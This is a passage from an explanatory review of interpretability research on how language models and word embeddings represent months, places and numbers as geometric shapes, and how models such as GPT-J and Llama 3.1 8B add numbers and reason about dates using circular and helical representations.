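For these tests, Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words and a window of 16 words on either side. The association between two months depended mostly on the interval between them, and the months formed the predicted ring. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves. The curve for years had small kinks around the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry.

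They then compared the predictions with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The model's representations of months formed a ring and those of years formed an open, rippled curve, as in the word embeddings. The way the model splits text made the match less clean in places. Gemma processes each digit separately, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations because they end in the same digits. For the states, the largest component mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

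The theory is also only approximate for word embeddings. The simplest version assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in practice about half are negative. The researchers give a weaker assumption that allows for this, but applying it requires the counts for every word in the vocabulary, so they used the simpler one for their predictions. These typically got the overall size of the curves wrong, but the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right.

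### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes only from months appearing near other months. They set every month-with-month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, treating the twelve words as unrelated. They then built embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table, and the months still formed a ring in the right order. The dot products between the months' embeddings were close to the deleted associations.

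The information survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions, one for each word in the vocabulary, could reproduce the twelve-by-twelve block of zeros. With only 1,000 dimensions, they keep the strongest patterns across the whole vocabulary, including the time of year. In a simple model where each word is most common in a particular season, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing 144 entries hardly affects them.

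To check this explanation, the researchers built embeddings from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs set to zero. The ring reappeared, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. When they used more words from the hundred most seasonal, the error fell roughly with the square root of the number of seasonal words.

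The experiment shows that the ring doesn't depend on any particular set of word pairs, at least in word embeddings. This also makes the statistical explanation harder to refute. If someone removed every sentence that mentions two months from a model's training data and still found a ring, the seasonal words could account for it. Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain a language model on altered text, so there is no equivalent test for Gemma.

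### Chords and the night sky

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory from shifts round the calendar to any group, meaning a set of moves that can be combined and undone, such as rotations and reflections. If applying the moves to a family of words leaves all their associations unchanged, this symmetry means that their coordinates must be entries of the basic matrices that represent the group. For shifts round a cycle, these entries are sines and cosines. The text then determines how large each component is.

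They first repeated the test for months on a much smaller sample of Wikipedia, with 17 million words. The interval between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the associations. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions averaged 0.96 over the first four components, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. With perfect symmetry, the two leading eigenvalues would have been equal, but they were 2.17 and 1.59, so the ring was about 17% longer in one direction than the other.

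A second test used 371 chorales by Bach, with the 24 major and minor chords in place of words. The symmetries were transposition, which shifts every note by the same amount, and inversion, which swaps major and minor chords. A table that obeyed both symmetries needed 19 separate numbers instead of 300 and still accounted for 82% of the variation. The embeddings had interleaved rings of major and minor chords in the order of the circle of fifths, in which C is next to G and G is next to D. Their positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the prediction. The strongest wave had five cycles per octave instead of one, presumably because chords a fifth apart appear together more often in Bach than chords a semitone apart. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, had the same arrangement.

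The third case began when Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, studied open models with around 100 billion parameters and found that most had a map of the night sky. The map was often among the largest components when the prompt asked what was close to a given object. A linear readout recovered up to 65–85% of the variation in position, depending on the model, and the typical error was 12 to 21 degrees in the best cases. The map was a sphere, and they checked that it wasn't a by-product of a flat representation.

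Storan and colleagues predicted that if association depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on the surface of a ball. The first three are a point's three coordinates in space, so plotting them gives a sphere. The next five vary faster across the sky, like the wave that bends the ring of months into a saddle. In five of the seven models they reanalysed, the components came in roughly this order. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was a clear exception, with its components scrambled.

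The evidence that this pattern comes from text is weaker. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, the association between sky objects had almost no correlation with their positions (0.01). Storan and colleagues therefore searched 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which the correlation was significant, all stargazing guides. Embeddings from these books gave a rough sphere, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for the Mistral Large 2 language model. Some resemblance to a sphere was likely, because they had chosen the books whose associations matched the sky, but the result shows that such text exists. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much of this text would give a sphere as clear as Mistral's. A large training set may well contain that much, but nobody has traced the model's sphere to such text.

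### Is the shape useful?

Modell and colleagues ask what a curve in activation space must be like to represent a concept faithfully. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as dates separated by a number of days. They assume first that the values and their representations match one to one, without jumps, and second that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their representations depends only, and smoothly, on the distance between the values. From these assumptions they prove that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values. The second assumption is close to translation symmetry, and the statistical theory gives a reason why something like it might hold.

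Their tests show that the obvious measure of distance isn't always the right one. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart, so equal intervals between years didn't correspond to equal distances. The distances fitted much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the formula after the ordinary scale had failed, so one shouldn't read too much into the exact fit.

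Modell and colleagues also suggest that a network bends a simple timeline through many dimensions because the resulting ripples are useful to later layers. A later layer can calculate any weighted sum of the coordinates. If the year is stored on a simple arc, a weighted sum can do little more than recover the year. If the curve also has coordinates for the year's square, cube and so on, a weighted sum can pick out a single decade or compute many other functions of the year.

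Usefulness to later layers probably isn't the whole explanation for the ripples, because the curves in word embeddings also have ripples, and word embedding models have no later layers. Training could still strengthen the ripples that are useful to a transformer, or the statistics of text could supply the shape at the start of training and later layers could then learn to use it.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give an example of that second possibility. They trained transformers to memorise which points in a large artificial network are linked to each other. The models' vectors for the points reflected the layout of the whole network, including distances between points that had never appeared together in training, although the models could have stored the links as a lookup table with arbitrary vectors.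 The layout also made it easy for the models to do a difficult task, which was to name the route from the centre when given the end of a long path. They could do this even for paths they had never seen as a whole, apparently by using the position of the end point instead of retracing every link.

Their result also shows that the statistical explanation is incomplete, because the statistics alone don't force a transformer to adopt the geometry. The shape emerged even when the number of dimensions wasn't limited and a lookup table would have been just as compact. In a very simple network, they could relate the shape to a bias toward the leading eigenvectors that arises during training, but they leave the cause in transformers open.

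### Where word embeddings stop

The proofs are about word embeddings, which have one vector for each spelling, so the month "May" shares a vector with the verb "may". In the smaller Wikipedia sample, "may" appears about six times as often as any other month, mostly as a verb. Storan and colleagues used a simple rule to keep only the roughly 16% of occurrences that looked like dates, which raised the average match with the predicted ring from 0.90 to 0.96. Karkada and colleagues mostly left May out when choosing the directions for their plots.

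Gemma can separate the two meanings of "May" when the prompt provides context. When Karkada and colleagues gave it only the name of a month, May stayed out of place in every layer. With "The month of the year is" in front, the distortion faded from one layer to the next. The model starts with something like the average over all uses of "May" and corrects it using the context. The theory doesn't describe that correction, or how the surrounding text shifts the whole weekday ring, which Gupta and colleagues measured. The agreement between Gemma and the predictions is therefore an empirical finding, and it might not extend to concepts whose meaning depends more heavily on context.

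### Why toy networks are different

The statistical explanation can't account for the circles in toy networks. In the complete set of sums modulo 113, every number appears equally often with every other number and with every answer. Pairs therefore have no statistical association, and a word embedding model trained on the sums would have no basis for forming a circle. The order of the numbers exists only in the relation between all three parts of a sum. A toy network has to learn an arrangement that captures this relation to answer sums it hasn't seen, and a circle is an efficient one.

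The two kinds of circle also tend to differ in their frequencies. In the circle of months, the slowest wave is the largest and faster waves are progressively smaller, because nearby months tend to appear together in text. In toy networks, the frequencies that remain after training depend largely on the random starting weights, and may not include the slowest wave.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* traces month circles to correlations in text. If simple word embeddings have a calendar circle too, finding one in a language model isn't evidence that the model uses an algorithm. The model could still learn to calculate with a circle that it has for other reasons.

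Similar caution applies to maps and timelines. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had used linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama 2, and took the probes' success as evidence for the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on fixed word vectors for about 40,000 of the same places and 38,000 of the same figures. Using only the average of the vectors for the words in each name, the probes explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates and 42–57% of the variation in year of death. One clue in the vectors is spelling, since the names of eastern places are closer to British forms like "learnt" and "organising".

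Llama-2-7B did better, with 87% for coordinates and 78% for year of death. But averaged word vectors don't distinguish between places with the same name, such as the many Springfields. Barenholtz's vectors for individual Wikipedia articles reached 79% for coordinates and 80% for year of death, about level with Llama on the dates. Llama still placed locations much more precisely, with a typical error of 760 kilometres against 2,450. Much of its advantage over word vectors came from putting places in the right country, which alone would explain about 96% of the variation. When Barenholtz left an entire continent out of the training data, no representation could place it.

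Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding can't show that language models have internal maps, which leaves open whether they do. The comparison also doesn't cover interventions, because a table of fixed vectors has no later computation to disturb.

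## How do language models represent and add numbers?

Language models appear to add numbers partly by adding angles on circles, as toy networks do. One circle represents the last digit, which wraps round from 9 to 0, and another represents the last two digits, which wrap round from 99 to 0. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so a model could instead add 17 and 25 by placing numbers along a line and adding distances.

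Many models treat each number up to a few hundred as one token. The token for 17 isn't made up of a separate 1 and 7, so the model has to learn from text that 17 and 27 have anything in common.

### A helix with several circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models of similar size on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

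A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for the numbers up to about 360 had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Below 100, the direction of greatest variation also rose almost steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore proposed a shape with a straight part and several circles:

activation for a ≈ a × u + sum over T of [cos(2πa/T) × v_T + sin(2πa/T) × w_T], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

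Here u, v_T and w_T are vectors that a regression finds separately for each layer, after PCA reduces the activations to 100 dimensions. With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, like a spring. Adding 1 to the number moves the point round the circle and a little way along the axis. With four circles sharing one axis, the shape is a generalised helix.

The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 because its wave was large and because people write numbers in base ten. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they added a single number to the list, but later tests suggested that the model does use this period.

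This helix fit is less likely to be spurious than a circular probe's, because Kantamneni and Tegmark predicted the activation from the number and used only nine coefficients to fit each coordinate across a hundred numbers. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, substituting the resulting helix into the model had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked for the other 20%.

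### Adding 17 and 25

On a circle of period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a/T. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles and find the answers whose angles match the total.

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 25 | Total, less full turns | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
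| 100 | 61.2° | 90° | 151.2° | 42, 142 |

The circle of period 100 could in principle narrow the answer to 42 or 142 by itself, but 42 and 43 are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 2° would be enough to give the wrong answer. The two numbers are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

Suppose that the four circles count equally and that each scores an answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total on that circle, as in the Clock. Then 42 scores 4, while 41 and 43 score 1.12. The next-highest scores below 100 belong to 32 and 52, which get 3.81 because they match 42 on every circle except the slowest. The number 142 also scores 4, so something else has to rule it out, possibly the straight part. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons whose effects on the scores had a period of 200, which would put 42 and 142 half a cycle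 apart.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Failure to carry doesn't seem to explain the answers that were ten too low, since sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among them.

Adding numbers by their positions along a line would be imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations that accounted for 99.7% of the variation, but for the numbers from 0 to 99 this still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. When they added numbers using positions along this line, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The circles may therefore protect against noise.

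### Does GPT-J use the helix?

To test this, they took pairs of sums such as 17 + 25 and 60 + 25. While the model ran on the second sum, they replaced its activation at "60" with a substitute for the activation at "17", and measured how much the score of 42 rose. Using the real activation for 17 shows roughly how large the effect can be. They built the other substitutes from the helix, the circles without the straight part, the nine largest principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J.

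| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

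For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation. The circles do nearly as well without the straight part, presumably because the circle of period 100 gives every number below 100 its own angle. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damages addition about as much as removing the whole activation. These results are strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

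The helix captures less of what GPT-J uses for other tasks. It does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. The equation is the most informative case because its answer is just a. The helix recovers only 68% of the effect there, so the activations must contain something else that the model uses even to repeat a number.

### From two helices to one

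Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The best evidence for the combined helix comes from the final token, where, at some layers, a substitute activation built only from the helix for a + b worked better than one built from 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark also modelled the inputs to GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. With these modelled inputs, GPT-J reached about 75% of the performance it had with the same neurons' real inputs. The inputs were mostly waves in a and b separately up to layer 18, and mostly waves in a + b after that.

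Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines, and the Pizza algorithm would also produce waves in a + b. So the experiments support the claim that GPT-J adds angles, but they don't settle how it does so. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock might be only one of several methods the model uses.

The helix for a + b also fitted Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, although the helix for a worked. The researchers suspected that Llama's gated MLPs were the reason. A neuron in a gated MLP computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a smooth threshold and multiplies the results. In principle, if one sum gave cos θa and the other gave cos θb, the neuron could multiply them directly, as the Clock requires.

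Feucht and colleagues have since found much of the missing step. At the final token, they could read waves in a + b with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In the MLP at layer 18, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, in separate groups for these six periods. Each neuron adds a vector lying mainly in the plane of its group's circle, and together the vectors in a group point towards the angle of a + b. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced the model's addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%, with most of the new errors on sums of two large numbers.

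Just 28 neurons do much of the addition, and they do it by adding angles. But they don't implement a textbook Clock algorithm, because both weighted sums in each neuron depend on both numbers. Two of the neurons have period 2 and distinguish odd answers from even ones. In calendar questions, which rely on many of the same neurons, switching off these two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

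### Rough size and exact last digit

Before the helix work, Zhou, Fu and colleagues found a related pattern, reported in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260 in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", which it learned to do with 99.7% accuracy. They broke down each layer's effect on the answer scores into waves. For this example, slow waves raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108, while fast waves, with periods of about 10 or less, raised the scores of numbers with particular remainders, such as all even numbers.

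Removing the slow waves from the MLPs' outputs cut accuracy to 36%. The wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 and still had the right last digit. Removing the fast waves from the attention outputs cut accuracy to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing slow waves from the attention outputs or fast waves from the MLPs' outputs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The model therefore works out the answer's rough size and last digit partly separately, and uses both to narrow down the answer.

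MLPs perform most of the computation in GPT-J, so the split between attention and MLPs probably varies from model to model. The errors are more consistent across models. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J four worked examples before each question, 93% of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten. The figure was 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took this as a sign that these closed models also use waves, but a model that handles digits separately could make the same errors by getting one digit wrong.

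### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue that models represent each digit separately. When they asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the model added by moving along a number line, they argue, a small error would turn 833 into a nearby number such as 831 or 834, and rarely into 633.

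They trained a separate circular probe for each digit, in base 10 and in several other bases, using 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 for training and the rest for testing. In base 10, the probes got every digit of a number right 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy in other bases rarely exceeded 20%. A single circular probe for the whole number almost never identified it exactly. Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, while Llama has single tokens for the numbers up to 999, so the result doesn't depend on the model seeing separate digits.

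A code with one circle per digit differs from the helix in the tens place. On the helix's circle of period 100, each step from 10 to 19 moves the point by 3.6°. On a circle for the tens digit, all ten numbers sit at the same point, and the step from 19 to 20 moves it by 36°. But these probes can't reliably distinguish the two codes, because either would produce high accuracy in base 10. Rotating the period-100 circle back by 16.2° puts every number within 16.2° of the correct position for its tens digit. The digits are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the right answer if there is no noise.

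Levy and Geva's intervention is also less precise than their probes. They gave Llama sums such as 375 + 0 and flipped the activation to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5. Flipping the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10–15% of the time, depending on the digit, though about half of the answers were close. An intervention along a line succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but the model must also represent the number in some other form, or have passed it on before the edit.

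### Why the periods follow base ten

Different language models tend to represent numbers with the same periods, while a toy network's periods depend largely on its random starting weights. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all the transformers, other kinds of language model and older word embeddings it examined. It also found the same peaks in a list of how often each number appears in text, with no model involved.

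The simplest explanation for these periods is that round numbers are especially common. A bump at every tenth number is a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, so it produces peaks at those periods. Peaks alone therefore aren't evidence that a model has arranged the numbers in a useful way.

Fu and colleagues showed exactly what the peaks do establish. Group N numbers by their remainder when divided by T, and average the embeddings in each group. Then

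spread of the group averages = (total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers) / N

A peak means that the groups' averages differ, but the numbers within each group may be so scattered that the groups overlap. For example, a number n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, could be placed on a line at r + Bm. The peak at period 10 is the same whether B is 0.01 or 100. When B is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 7 are close to 7 and easy to separate from the others. When B is 100, they are at 7, 107, 207 and so on, with numbers ending in other digits in between.

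Trained models can also have waves at period 10 without encoding the last digit in a way that a linear probe can read. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on the same ten billion tokens of text. The LSTM had the stronger waves at period 10, but a linear probe on its embeddings identified the last digit only about as often as chance. A probe on the transformer's embeddings was right for about 87% of numbers.

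They then altered the text to see what the transformer learns the last digit from. When they replaced each number with one drawn at random according to how common it is, the peaks remained but the probe fell to chance. The probe's accuracy was about 36% when they swapped the sequences of numbers between texts, which separates numbers from the words around them, and about 50% when they allowed only one number in each stretch of text. So the transformer learns from both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby, which fits the finding that month circles come from many overlapping patterns in text. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 did little better than chance even with the original text. Our writing system makes the last digit useful, but presumably little in ordinary text depends on a number's remainder modulo 7.

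Arithmetic practice can also produce these periods, but only if the numbers are long enough. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, splitting the numbers into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is then

(token from a + token from b + carry) modulo 1,000

In this modular addition task, the models developed clear representations of the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted in one token, the sums did not wrap around, and the representations varied with the random initialization and the training method.

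This helps explain an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on sums with single-token answers and found no short-period waves. The model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached only 54%, but it learned to add with 100% accuracy when given number embeddings from a model already trained on ordinary text.

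Changing the base gives the most direct evidence. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in different bases. In base 15, the models could separate remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. They point out that 10 and 15 each split into two factors with no common divisor, while 16 doesn't, so addition modulo 16 can't be divided into smaller independent problems in the same way.

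### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gives a very different account, in which these models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". The study covered all four basic operations in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In the second half of Llama 3 8B's layers, 200 neurons per layer were enough to preserve most of the model's performance on any one operation. When the researchers plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the question, they often saw a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons responded to particular remainders, for instance when the first number was even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and their effects add up.

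An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. When the model answered incorrectly, plenty of neurons still matched the question, but they promoted the right answer slightly less strongly. This is only weak evidence against an algorithm such as the Clock, because a noisy Clock would also make mistakes.

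Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path combines their rough sizes into an estimate near 92. Another includes a feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

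A neuron that adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, and becomes active when the total is above zero, can't detect only sums equal to 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if it is active for both of the first pair, it must be active for at least one of the second. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which could be a set of lookup entries like these or the Clock's multiplication.

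The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 1, 2 or 3 follows a rule about the last digit, but a wave of period 10 with a threshold would produce the same responses. A response to a range such as 150 to 180 could likewise come from the top of a slower wave. Both groups of researchers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and they may often have been describing the same neurons.

The helix explains why the rules have the periods they do, how the model represents the numbers before combining them, and why errors of ten are so common. It doesn't explain how GPT-J multiplies and divides, and some features in Haiku, such as one for answers that start with 95, don't fit the helix's few waves. The heuristics account covers more operations and more irregular neurons. But it explains less about how the model produces each pattern from its inputs, and its categories are ones that people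 found easy to recognise.

### What carries over from toy networks

Like the toy networks, language models represent each number with several circles, and they combine the angles of two numbers into the angle of the sum.

Language models use the periods of the decimal system, so the periods in a toy network, which have no meaning outside its one task, don't carry over. Language models also need waves with longer periods or a linear component, because the size of an ordinary sum matters.

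Language models add numbers by combining several mechanisms rather than using one clean circuit. In GPT-J, rough estimates, last-digit codes and less regular neurons all contribute to the answer, and the roles of such mechanisms vary between models. Gemma 2 9B receives every digit as a separate token, so it would also have to combine the digits of each number before it could add the numbers on a helix like GPT-J's.

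## Do language models use the calendar circles to reason about dates?

Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a ring, but it doesn't answer "What month is six months after August?" by going round the ring. The philosophical paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls this surprising, because the ring offers a natural way to find the answer. The sum is 8 + 6 modulo 12, which a toy network running the Clock algorithm would solve by adding angles, and this would automatically handle the step from December to January.

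Feucht and colleagues found that to find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the circles for ordinary numbers, which have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than with the calendar circles.

The two methods differ in whether they distinguish 14 from 2, and much of the evidence depends on this difference. On a circle with twelve positions, 14 and 2 are the same point. On the circle of period 10, 14 is at 144° and 2 is at 72°, so a model that adds on this circle still has to work out that 14 means February.

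### Questions that wrap round

The researchers asked about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. Within one cycle, the model got 82% of month questions right, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Over two cycles, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%. The table splits the two-cycle results by whether the answer lies past the end of the cycle, counting from January, Monday or midnight.

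| Task | Answer within the cycle | Answer past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

A network that added months by rotating around a circle should add four months to November as accurately as to January. Of the 144 month questions with offsets up to twelve, the model got 26 wrong, and all 26 required counting past December. Such questions also tend to have larger offsets, but that doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy.

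Still, this evidence is only suggestive, because accuracy depends heavily on the wording. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested the same model on the same 144 month sums, but worded them differently and compared only the model's scores for the twelve months. It got 95% right. When Feucht and colleagues rephrased the question to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth, the model got 19% right.

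### Where the model combines its inputs

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns directions by intervening on the model. Take the questions "six months after October" and "two months after April". The method looks for a few directions that hold the starting month and nothing else. Copying the first activation's components along these directions into the second should make the model answer December, two months after October. If the columns of R are the learned directions, the edited activation is

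h_new = h_second + R (Rᵀh_first − Rᵀh_second)

They repeated the search for the offset and the answer at every layer, always at the last token of the prompt. Eight directions were enough for months and weekdays, but hours required up to sixteen.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the expected answer for 93% of new pairs of questions, and swapping the offset did so for 98%. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time. Weekday questions, hour questions and plain sums such as "6 + 8 =" showed the same pattern at the same MLP, although the two inputs were harder to separate in plain sums. This single MLP therefore seems to do much of the work of combining the two inputs in all four tasks.

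If the model combined its inputs by rotating around the calendar ring, the ring should be visible when it combines them. Circular probes found the ring at the month's or day's own token throughout the network. At the last token, however, they didn't reliably find a ring of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

This negative result is limited because the researchers searched only the five largest principal components and could have missed a ring that accounted for little of the variance. The case against rotation therefore needs a test of what the activations at layer 18 contain.

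### Swapping sums and dates

If layer 18 produces an ordinary number, its output for "six months after August" should be interchangeable with its output for "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying activations between the two kinds of prompt, but only along the directions they had found for the answers. They had learned those directions separately for each task, without fitting them to make months match sums.

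Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a month question should make the model answer February, because 14 wraps around to the second month. At layer 18, copying from sums produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks. For months, the success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on ordinary questions. The model converted the sum into a month instead of answering "14".

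Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, made the model answer 14 and never made a month name more likely. Over 60% of the time, the model gave either the expected total or that total plus 100. The extra 100 probably appears because calendar questions never need the hundreds place. The numbers 42 and 142 also have the same position on every number circle from the addition experiments.

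The strongest evidence against rotation comes from questions with the same answer but different totals. Totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve. But after the copying, the model answered 3 in one case and 15 in the other, so layer 18 must hold the total before it wraps around at twelve.

The same method shows where some mistakes come from. When the model answered a month question incorrectly, copying still revealed the correct total 63% of the time. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model does this conversion.

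Weekdays fit the account less well. Copying from weekday questions gave totals that were four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, the most consistent results came from counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers suggest that the model has no settled numbering because weekdays have no standard one, but they acknowledge that they don't understand how it numbers them. Choosing the numbering after seeing the results also makes a match more likely, so months and hours provide better evidence.

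### Shared circles and shared neurons

The third test used Fourier probes that the researchers had trained only on plain sums. For each period, they read the cosine and sine of the total at layer 18 and replaced them with the values for a different total. Changing the total for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average over many prompts, these edits moved the model's output towards the intended month, weekday or hour. Directions learned from sums like 8 + 5 therefore affect answers about the calendar.

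The edits had to be very strong. The researchers enlarged each circle to ten times its natural radius and suggested that the circles at layer 18 may not fully override the later computation. Results also varied by prompt. The edits worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January."

The evidence from neurons doesn't depend on exaggerated activations. Feucht and colleagues selected neurons in the layer 18 MLP by how much of each neuron's output lay within the learned answer directions. This identified 28 neurons that do much of the model's plain addition, along with 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the calendar neurons except one hour neuron were among the 28. The addition neurons that weren't needed for months and weekdays had longer periods, which matter only for larger totals.

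The next table shows accuracy for offsets within one cycle. (The intact scores differ slightly from the earlier ones.)

| Task | Intact | 28 neurons off | Rest of that MLP off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons clearly matter, and they account for nearly all of this MLP's contribution. But without them the model still does much better than chance, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

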